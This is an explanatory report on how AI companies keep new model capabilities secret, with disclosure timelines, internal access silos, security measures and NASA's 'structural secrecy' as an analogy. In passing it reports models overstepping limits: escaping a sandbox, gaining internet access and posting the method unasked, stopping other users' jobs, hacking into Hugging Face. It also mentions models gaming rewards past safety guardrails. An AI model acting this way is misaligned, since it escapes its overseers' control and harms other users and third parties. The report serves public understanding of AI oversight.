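# Secrecy about new capabilities inside AI companies, and who decides what is done with them

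## What is kept secret, and from whom?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, use their models internally before the public hears of them. The internal-public gap is the time between a capability first existing inside a company and its public disclosure. During that time, the company largely controls who knows what the model can do. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that develop them, and a growing number to stay there, possibly for as long as they are in use.

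*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had put on the market, and that people there were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Because the sources are anonymous and speak in general terms, their account is better evidence that a gap exists between released and unreleased models than of how wide it is.

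### From training to release

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run it. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, a computer repeatedly adjusts them over an enormous body of text so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since predictable text takes less space to store. Pachocki regards most other methods in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

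In post-training, the next stage, fine-tuning on chosen examples turns the predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model works through tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, whether or not the developers intended it. Mills notes that more capable systems get better at gaming their rewards, even by bypassing safety guardrails when cheating raises the score. This is one way a model can become misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or follows rules other than those its developers intended.

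While developing a model, companies save versions of it, known as checkpoints or snapshots. Some versions never get the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Stix and colleagues describe companies experimenting with such "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request and are not available to the public. Insiders may therefore have access to abilities that customers never get, even after a model of the same name goes on sale.

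Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the later stages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026. A system card is a company's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Signs of very strong abilities appeared during training, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a usable snapshot before its staff could use it widely. For that day, only a small testing group had the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments, including capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology. The team also replayed a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding tools and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leadership reviewed the resulting recommendation, and internal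 use began on 24 February.

Internal deployment is an AI company's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not the public also has access. Stix and colleagues use a narrower definition, counting only systems available exclusively to the developer. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The advantage of their definition is that it still covers a model after its release, when the model may still be writing the code that trains its successor.

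Training and internal deployment can overlap. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview while work on the model continued, and the company counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with those versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job and it stopped all similar jobs, including other users'. Anthropic changed the training several times in response. The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying of these behaviours. Anthropic attributes this partly to restricting access to a few testers, which makes it harder to try the model in the variety of settings that ordinary internal use brings.

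Anthropic also gave the model to third-party evaluators, organisations outside the company that test its models. These evaluators, which included government bodies, examined risks such as cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 7 April Anthropic published the system card but did not make the model generally available, which is the usual last stage. It offered the model only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

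### Four different secrets

Calling a model "secret" conflates four things that a company can disclose separately: that the model exists, what it can do, how the company made it, and its weights.

A model's existence can become known indirectly. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could learn of a new pretraining run well before release from details about computing power and model families. Companies also reveal unreleased models on purpose when they show off results. Mills recounts that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood open for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Outsiders learn from such announcements that the models exist and are strong at mathematics, but not how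 capable they are at hacking or biology, the skills that bear most on public safety.

Companies keep how they made a model, including its data, algorithms and use of computing power, secret mainly from competitors. Anthropic describes the training data of Mythos Preview only in outline, as a proprietary mix of public web material, other datasets and text generated by other models. In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki published the company's internal record of log-perplexity. This measures how poorly a model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in text held back from its training, so lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 at the point where models began to consistently resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Frontier companies typically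 treat such figures as trade secrets, and no comparable ones from OpenAI's rivals were available.

Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stands, but they measure the result without revealing how to achieve it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself, and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, as saying, "More than Anthropic did!"

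The weights are the model itself, so a thief who copies them can use it without the company's permission or monitoring. Stix and colleagues list hostile states, terrorist groups and competitors among the possible thieves. They note that 20 companies have signed commitments to invest in protecting unreleased weights.

A company can be open about a model's capabilities while closely guarding its weights, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Almost nobody can run the model, but Anthropic disclosed that it could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws for which no fix exists yet) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic also reported an embarrassing incident from a test in which a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, gaining broad internet access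 on the way, and then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic said in a footnote that the weights are held on separate machines with significant extra security, and that the model had shown no ability to reach those machines.

In AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo recommends a general policy under which the public knows what the latest systems can do but terrorists do not have the weights. He writes that he used to think about openness too simplistically and now favours this compromise between near-total secrecy and publishing both weights and code.

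Even full disclosure of a model's capabilities would not reveal what the company does with the model, because that can't be inferred from test scores. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report which tasks their internal models perform, how long the models run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

### The circles of people who may know

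The people who train a model see its results first. Evaluators learn how it behaves under pressure, security staff learn where its weights are stored, and leadership receives summaries. Next come the rest of the staff, then outsiders with special standing (government officials, external testers, business partners), and finally the public.

Each company chooses how widely to share a new model internally. Stix and colleagues distinguish access for the whole company, possibly with contractors, from access for selected teams and access for a handful of individuals. In the narrowest case they consider, only the chief executive has access, and even the board does not. A silo is an arrangement in which one group holds information that other staff may not see. It lowers the risk that somebody misuses the model, but it also leaves fewer people able to object to what the group is doing. Stix and colleagues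 also point out that AI systems may be among the users, or could even be the only ones.

Having access to a model is different from knowing what it can do. An employee may use a model every day without having seen its biology results, while a government tester who has studied those results has no part in the company's daily work. The order in which people learn about a model can also vary. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic went from a small testing group to widespread internal use after a single day, and it shared early versions with some external pilot users during training. Outsiders mostly cannot reconstruct the sequence for other models. Charnock and colleagues would like companies to disclose, among other things, "who has access", with the approximate number of employees and their seniority. Stix and colleagues could not establish whether companies widen internal access step by step.

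Information also leaks out of these circles. The people who spoke to Mills said that stronger models existed and gave a general impression of how powerful they were. This is roughly what one would expect to leak first, since people can pass it on without sharing a document.

### A forecast and a fictional scenario

In April 2025 Kokotajlo predicted for AI Futures that if a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, the system's existence will by default be a closely guarded secret "for some months". He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that only a few teams inside a silo, the company's leadership and security, and selected people from the executive branch of the US government would know what the latest systems could do. He guessed that a gap of about three to nine months was already typical for new capabilities,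 and he considered such secrecy dangerous.

He reasons partly that companies will tighten their security, including through silos, and that a system that can do AI research lets a project run with fewer people than earlier secret projects in the technology industry needed. He says secrecy would fail if training an AGI requires something hard to hide, such as continuous learning from millions of customer conversations. He also says he is not confident in the overall picture.

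*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns similar expectations into a story about OpenBrain, a company invented to avoid singling out a real one. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and the company decides not to release it yet. Knowledge of its full abilities stays within an "elite silo" made up of the immediate team, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. China steals the model's weights a month later. Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing, because OpenBrain had promised to share models before "deployment" and had defined that as external deployment only. The public first hears of a much stronger successor, Agent-4, in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times.

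None of this happened, and *AI 2027* is not a record of any company's practice. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call it their best guess and say they aimed at predictive accuracy, but they concede that it depicts one of many possible futures. They later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Because Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario, it does not corroborate his forecast.

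Events up to late 2026 only partly test the forecast. Anthropic let much of its staff use Mythos Preview after a day's review and described the model's abilities to the public six weeks later, which doesn't look much like an elite silo. But Mythos Preview is not AGI by Kokotajlo's definition, since Anthropic gives examples of how it falls short of the company's research scientists and engineers. The stronger models that Mills describes are a closer test, and the evidence from them is mixed. Enough insiders know about them that more than two dozen sources talked to a reporter, but the public knows little about what they can do beyond their results in mathematics.

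## How long do capabilities exist before the public hears of them?

Kokotajlo guessed in his AI Futures essay, published in April 2025, that the gap is typically three to nine months, but he gave no data for this. The essay had been in his drafts for a year, so the guess may describe the industry of 2024 as much as that of 2025.

Measuring this delay requires knowing when each model's capability first existed and when the company told the public. Companies nearly always publish the second date but seldom the first. The table gives the earliest known date for each stage up to 24 November 2026. A cell is empty if no date is known or the stage had not happened by then.

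| Model | First known internal existence or use | First leak or partial disclosure | Company's announcement of the model | General access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | 7 February 2023 (unnamed, inside Microsoft's Bing) | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 (paying users) |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | By 22 November 2023 (apparent forerunner) | 22 November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 (preview, paying users) |
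| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (wide internal use) | March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 (in testing) | By 1 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | | September 2026 | | |
| Unreleased Claude used for the Riemann proof | 6 October 2026 (start of the work) | 20 November 2026 | | |

### GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

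GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. About seven months later, on 14 March 2023, OpenAI announced it and gave paying ChatGPT users access. Some people had already been using GPT-4 for weeks without knowing it, because it powered the Bing chatbot that Microsoft launched on 7 February. At the launch, Microsoft described the model only as a new and more powerful one from OpenAI. It confirmed in March that the model was GPT-4.

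The history of o1 is less clear. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. On 22 November 2023, Reuters had reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, a name the press later used for o1. If Q* was the first sign of the same ability, OpenAI had it at least nine and a half months before releasing o1-preview. But the link between Q* and o1 rests on press reports, and Q* seems to have been an early research result, far from a model that could be sold.

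### Mythos Preview and Astra

For Mythos Preview, 42 days passed between the start of wide internal use and the publication of its system card. News of the model became public during that time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post describing the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Meanwhile, Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

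Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, so the last cell in its row is empty. The nearest thing to general access came with its successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published their system card on 9 June, 105 days after wide internal use of Mythos Preview began. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the two models are identical except that Fable 5, the version for general use, is restricted from responding to prompts about security, biology or chemistry. Ordinary customers could read about the hacking ability in April and use a closely related model in June, but they still could not use that ability.

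OpenAI has given no starting date for Astra. The internal deployment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted use before staff could use the model more broadly as a coding agent, but does not give that period's start date or length. The earliest press report, The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra*, was out by 1 August. It cited a report in The Information that the models were already in testing and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shown them to politicians and regulators in Washington that week.

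On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in its safety framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It still called the evidence preliminary on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). About a week later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page for businesses listed the model as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex (its coding tool) and the programming interface.

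The public learned of Astra's cyber rating within a day of OpenAI assigning it. That is quick, but the day covers only the time after the company made its finding, and the ability must have existed before anyone tested for it. Sometimes the company itself is slow to notice. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and according to Fortune (2026) OpenAI did not know for a week. Anthropic admitted that late in its evaluations of Mythos Preview it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

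### How far others have verified the mathematics

The main public evidence of what the last two models in the table can do is mathematics. This evidence is unusually good because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that produced it.

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, announced it on 20 November. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The position of those zeros determines how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

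A computer-checked proof can still mislead if the formal statement differs subtly from the famous conjecture, the code proves something other than that statement, or the checking program has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, addressed each of these possibilities. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checking programs accepted the proof, including some by third parties and in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, given the usual foundations of set theory. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof,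 in case the source files contained malicious code. They declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a separate record of the checks. He confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The verified theorems also cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions.

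The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. This is due more to the institute's rules than to any known fault in the proof. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Mathematicians will also need longer to understand the proof than the computer needed to check it. When asked whether he understood it, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University answered "Not yet" in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He expected that a proof that passed the computer check would very probably satisfy him too, once he had worked through it.

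OpenAI's results have been verified much less consistently. In September OpenAI said that its technology had been key to a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, and in November the Associated Press was still calling this a claim. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Next Web reported that month, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others. Engadget noted in *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* that confirming the solutions could take some time. The manuscripts with Lean proofs can go through the same sort of checks as Alpöge's, but somebody has to read the arguments in the rest.

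### What a striking result leaves out

A correct proof shows that someone working with the model could produce it, but not how much that person contributed or how many attempts failed. Alpöge, a number theorist, had been planning for this problem since his student days. In his account, as told in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then supplied the decisive step, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Checking the Lean code confirms the theorem but not his account of who did what.

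Anthropic had reported earlier, in August, that an unreleased model had made partial progress on the same problem. The theorem was much weaker, but the disclosure was in some ways more informative about the model. According to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*, an employee told the model to really try to solve the problem. It then worked on its own for about a day and a half, split the task among 60 subagents, tested 650 ideas and produced 31 million tokens of output. From those figures, outsiders can get some idea of what the model can do without a specialist's help and how much computing it needs. It is unclear whether Alpöge used the same model in the autumn.

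Publicity about a model's mathematical ability can also leave out the facts that matter most for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, which had made headlines in May for its mathematics, had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event and two months after OpenAI had celebrated the model's mathematics without mentioning misalignment. Nobody has shown that this was also the model behind the October manuscripts.

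Astra's first publicity had a similar slant, though probably for a more innocent reason. According to The Decoder, OpenAI presented it in Washington as a system for long, complex projects and advanced mathematics. The cyber finding came about a week later, from evaluations OpenAI said it had run in the previous few days, so Altman may not have known about it at the time of the presentation.

System cards come much closer to a full account because they cover many abilities and report failures as well as successes. But they are better at showing the least a model can do than the most. Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and its staff's judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had been trained on some of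 those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Published results can also change. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions nearly three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the original test.

### The guess against the record

Kokotajlo's guess concerns the time until a capability is public knowledge, so the comparison below leaves general access aside.

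| Model | From first known internal date to disclosure | Against three to nine months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6½ to 7½ months | Inside |
| o1 | At least 9½ months, if Q* was its forerunner | Slightly longer |
| Mythos Preview | At least 42 days, or 1.4 months | Shorter, unless the ability appeared well before wide internal use |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least 6 days | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | | Cannot tell |
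| Claude used for the Riemann proof | At least 45 days, if one version did all the work | Cannot tell |

The two older cases fit the guess fairly well. The 2026 gaps look much shorter, but most are minimums because they are counted from the earliest date outsiders know. The gap for Mythos Preview would be at least three months if its strongest abilities existed by 7 January, about seven weeks before staff got wide access. That is possible, since Anthropic has not dated the early signs it saw during training. Nine months looks unlikely, though the only evidence for this is the six-week announcement.

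Alpöge announced the Riemann proof four days after the last entry in a timeline of the work, which he says Claude compiled and which runs from 6 October to 16 November. He had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about announcing it just as the company was preparing to list on the stock market, and he published the day after the listing. The four-day delay applies only to the proof, and no date is available for when Anthropic first had a model capable of finding it.

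In 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 on the day it released the model. By 2026, it had told the public about Astra's possible cyber abilities 27 days before release, and Anthropic had described Mythos Preview without offering it for general use. The public can therefore learn about a capability sooner but wait longer to use it.

### The cases nobody can count

Neither table can include a capability that a company never discloses, or one that it has yet to disclose. The observed gaps are therefore shorter on average than the true ones. Suppose a company gains four new capabilities in the same month and discloses one after a month, another after two months, a third after ten months and the last one never. After six months, an outsider can see two gaps, which average a month and a half. After a year, the outsider can see three, which average more than four months, and the capability that stayed secret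 is still not counted.

Some models have come to light only because something went wrong. Fortune reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not publicly named, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Without the attack, the public might never have heard of it. News of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems came out when OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. There are mostly no dates for the stronger unreleased models that Mills described.

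The bias can also run the other way, toward longer gaps. Reporters have more reason to trace the origins of a famous model than a minor one, and a long period of secrecy makes a better story, which may be partly why the history of Q* is on record. But this affects only capabilities that eventually became public. The table shows that gaps of six weeks and seven months have both occurred, but it can't be used to work out the typical gap for everything the companies have built.

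### Why the same gap hides more when progress is faster

Even if the delay before the public hears of new capabilities stayed the same, the public would fall further behind as progress sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but its data from 2024 onwards suggest a doubling time of four months or less.

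If the horizon doubles every *d* months and the public is *g* months behind, the internal model's horizon is 2^(*g*/*d*) times as long as the public model's. With a six-month gap and a seven-month doubling time, that is 2^(6/7), or about 1.8 times as long. With the same gap and a four-month doubling time, it is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 times as long. So if the best publicly known model can handle an eight-hour task, the internal one can handle a task of about 14 hours in the slower case and 23 hours in the faster one.

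| Gap | Hidden factor, doubling every 7 months | Hidden factor, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, so companies would have to cut a six-month gap to less than three and a half months to keep the hidden factor at 1.8. At the faster rate, Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months corresponds to anywhere from less than one doubling to more than two.

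The formula assumes smooth growth, but new models arrive in jumps. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend. The public misses more than the formula suggests during a gap that includes such a jump, and may miss almost nothing during a gap between jumps. The time horizon is also measured mostly on software tasks with clear criteria for success, which are tidier than most real work, and a model that succeeds half the time may be far too unreliable to use unsupervised. Few very long tasks are available for testing, so the figures for the strongest models are the least certain.

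A model that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long is not necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous. OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking depends on whether a model can do particular things, such as developing working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. A small improvement can move a model past that threshold, while a large improvement in mathematics might not.

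## Who learns of a new ability first, and how is the knowledge confined?

The people who train a model see the first signs of what it will be able to do, but these signs are coarse. During pretraining they watch the loss curve, a graph of how badly the model predicts text as training goes on. A falling curve shows that the model is improving, but not at what. The loss is an average over all the test text, so a rare skill barely changes it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.5. The average then falls by 2.5/10,000, or 0.00025. OpenAI gives 0.76 as the total loss at which its models began solving open mathematics problems. Relative to that total, the drop is about 0.03%, which nobody would notice. Training staff also read samples of the model's output, but these only cover the prompts they happen to try.

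In reinforcement learning, staff can look at individual attempts at a task. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two checks the company made when training Mythos Preview. Before training, it searched the practice tasks for loopholes that would let the model earn rewards without doing the work, and during training it monitored the model's attempts. It fixed numerous faulty tasks but admits that it did not catch all of them in time. Such checks are mainly meant to catch bad habits, so they could miss a dangerous skill that a model acquires by doing its tasks properly.

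Evaluators see test scores. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that the company tested several snapshots of the model and considered the trend during training as well as the scores of the versions it might release. Its evidence includes automated tests and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Evaluators therefore know far more than training staff about a model's abilities in hacking or biology, but only about the abilities that somebody thought to test.

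Employees discover other abilities while using the model for their own work. Anthropic counts their reports as evidence, though it calls them "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". It also published a selection of striking outputs that staff had collected over several weeks, because formal tests often fail to capture a model's character.

Leaders mostly see summaries. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings on a model's capabilities, ask colleagues for feedback and pass the material to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final judgement on how the model changes the company's risk assessment.

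### An ability nobody trained for

Mythos Preview's skill at hacking shows that an ability can exist before anyone measures it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anthropic says the early signs it saw during training concerned the model's general abilities, and that its testing revealed the leap in hacking.

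According to the article, the security tests took place in the preceding month, but staff had been using an early version since February. The tool that much of the company was using therefore probably had the skill before anyone knew its full extent. The exact order is uncertain without a date for Anthropic's first hacking test.

The 24-hour review also missed the model's most worrying actions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had been concerned about long-running tasks with network access, which are hard to test thoroughly in advance.

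A company can only keep quiet about an ability it knows of, but securing a model's weights protects unknown abilities too.

### Tents, logs and locked rooms

In *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey argue that secrecy exists in all organisations, from the protection of client data to confidential gossip, and that keeping secrets is itself a form of work.

The best-documented arrangement at an AI company is OpenAI's "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays a Financial Times report, states that employees can open only projects they have specific clearance for. While OpenAI was developing o1 under the code name Strawberry, staff working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes even senior staff as walled off from one another, depending on the project.

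OpenAI tightened other controls in the months before July 2025. It kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, and introduced biometric access controls, which identify people by physical features such as fingerprints. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI vetted staff more thoroughly. The company also hired Dane Stuckey, a former security chief at the software company Palantir, and added Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board. Most of this comes from the Financial Times, which relied on several unnamed sources, so repetition in other articles adds little to its reliability.

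The tightening reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Tents and offline systems would not prevent distillation, because it only needs a model's answers, which a paying customer can collect. These measures instead protect against an employee or intruder taking weights or research.

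Software companies also commonly use restricted repositories, where only listed employees can open the code, and access logs, which record who opened what. The logs can help an investigator narrow down who took a document, but they don't block anyone who has permission. In his essay for AI Futures, Kokotajlo expects a future company's security team to want AI to watch the network and work out which employees might be leaking.

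| Measure | What it mainly protects | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Code-named project with need-to-know access | Methods, and knowledge of capabilities while few people have the model | Conversation by people inside the project |
| Offline systems | Weights | An insider who can reach the machines |
| Biometric access controls | Weights and methods | Anyone whose job gives them entry |
| Restricted repositories | Methods | What a departing employee remembers |
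| Access logs | Weights and documents, by deterring theft and helping to trace it | Anything people pass on by word of mouth |
| Leak investigations | Methods and knowledge of capabilities, mostly by deterrence | The first leak, which has already happened |
| Redaction of published reports | Methods, and details that would help someone misuse the model | Disclosure by readers of the full version |

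Knowledge of capabilities is the hardest to hold, since one sentence is enough to reveal that a model can break into operating systems.

Anthropic shared the full text of its risk update for Mythos Preview with its technical employees generally, rather than only with particular teams. An internal Stress-Testing Team also had access. Anthropic removed passages from the public version if they might help someone misuse the model, or if they would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. It planned to show the full text to some external reviewers, and to ask every reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate.

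Anthropic also restricts the model itself. Mythos Preview could use computing resources inside the company but had no permission to manage access controls, so it could not officially grant access to itself or anyone else. Published measures may not work, however. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

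### Structural secrecy

Leaders can also be unaware of a problem that nobody has tried to hide. In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for overseeing it. Psych Safety's summary of her earlier book on the subject lists its elements as the division of labour, segmented information, and silos both between work groups and up the hierarchy.

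Her main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather endangered the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

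Vaughan looks at the years before that decision. Hot gas first eroded an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, although the design specifications allowed no erosion. Engineers inspected the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted the erosion. Later flights came back safely, which made the next case easier to accept.

NASA held a four-level review before every launch, but engineers passed up to the higher levels their conclusion that the risk was acceptable. Top administrators depended on the project teams for both data and analysis, so the review ratified that conclusion. Safety staff heard of a problem only if engineers had classed it as serious, and they lacked the independence to run their own tests. On the eve of the Challenger launch, 34 people in three locations joined an emergency teleconference about the cold, but nobody told a safety representative about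 it.

Sharing information more widely does not necessarily solve the problem. When foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch in 2003, videos of the impact circulated throughout NASA, and the agency had 16 days before the shuttle was due to re-enter the atmosphere. Safety staff attended the mission managers' meetings, but they had little authority, relied on other people's analysis, and raised no objection. Managers asked worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the normal rule was to prove that it was safe.

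An evaluation report on an AI model can lose information in a similar way. Suppose a tester reads 1,000 transcripts and finds three in which the model gets round a restriction with a trick she has never seen before. Her results table gives a rate of 0.3%. A specialist summarising a dozen tests calls the rate low, and the page that reaches the chief executive describes the overall risk as very low. Nobody has written anything false, but nobody has reported that the trick was new. The tester may also not know that a colleague in another team saw the same trick that week. If their projects are kept secret from each other, they may not be allowed to compare notes.

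Readers can also miss a finding in a long document. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission found that NASA's list of critical items contained so many problems that each looked less serious. Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview, only one of the documents about that model, is nearly 60 pages long.

Anthropic's reasoning in that document partly resembles NASA's. It treats the absence of warning signs in earlier models as some evidence that a new model developed in a similar way has no dangerous hidden goals. But Anthropic also says it gives this argument less weight than before, because the jump in ability from the previous model was unusually large. NASA's engineers stopped passing qualifications of this sort upward. Asking colleagues for feedback before the final judgement gives dissenters another chance to object, although the Columbia case suggests that this will help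 only if they have enough standing to be heard.

Vaughan's work shows how structural secrecy operates, but not how often it leads to harm. She studied two disasters and did not compare them with organisations that had the same structure but no accident.

### Outsiders who heard early

Anthropic's private warnings to senior US officials about Mythos Preview did not stay private for long. In March 2026, top AI and government officials told Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, that Anthropic, OpenAI and others would soon release models that were alarmingly good at hacking. In a newsletter for company bosses, VandeHei then passed on a warning from a source briefed on the models that a large attack could come that year.

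Officials who are briefed depend on the people running the project for both the facts and the interpretation, much like NASA's top administrators. External testers were in a better position because they had the model itself and could form their own view of its abilities.

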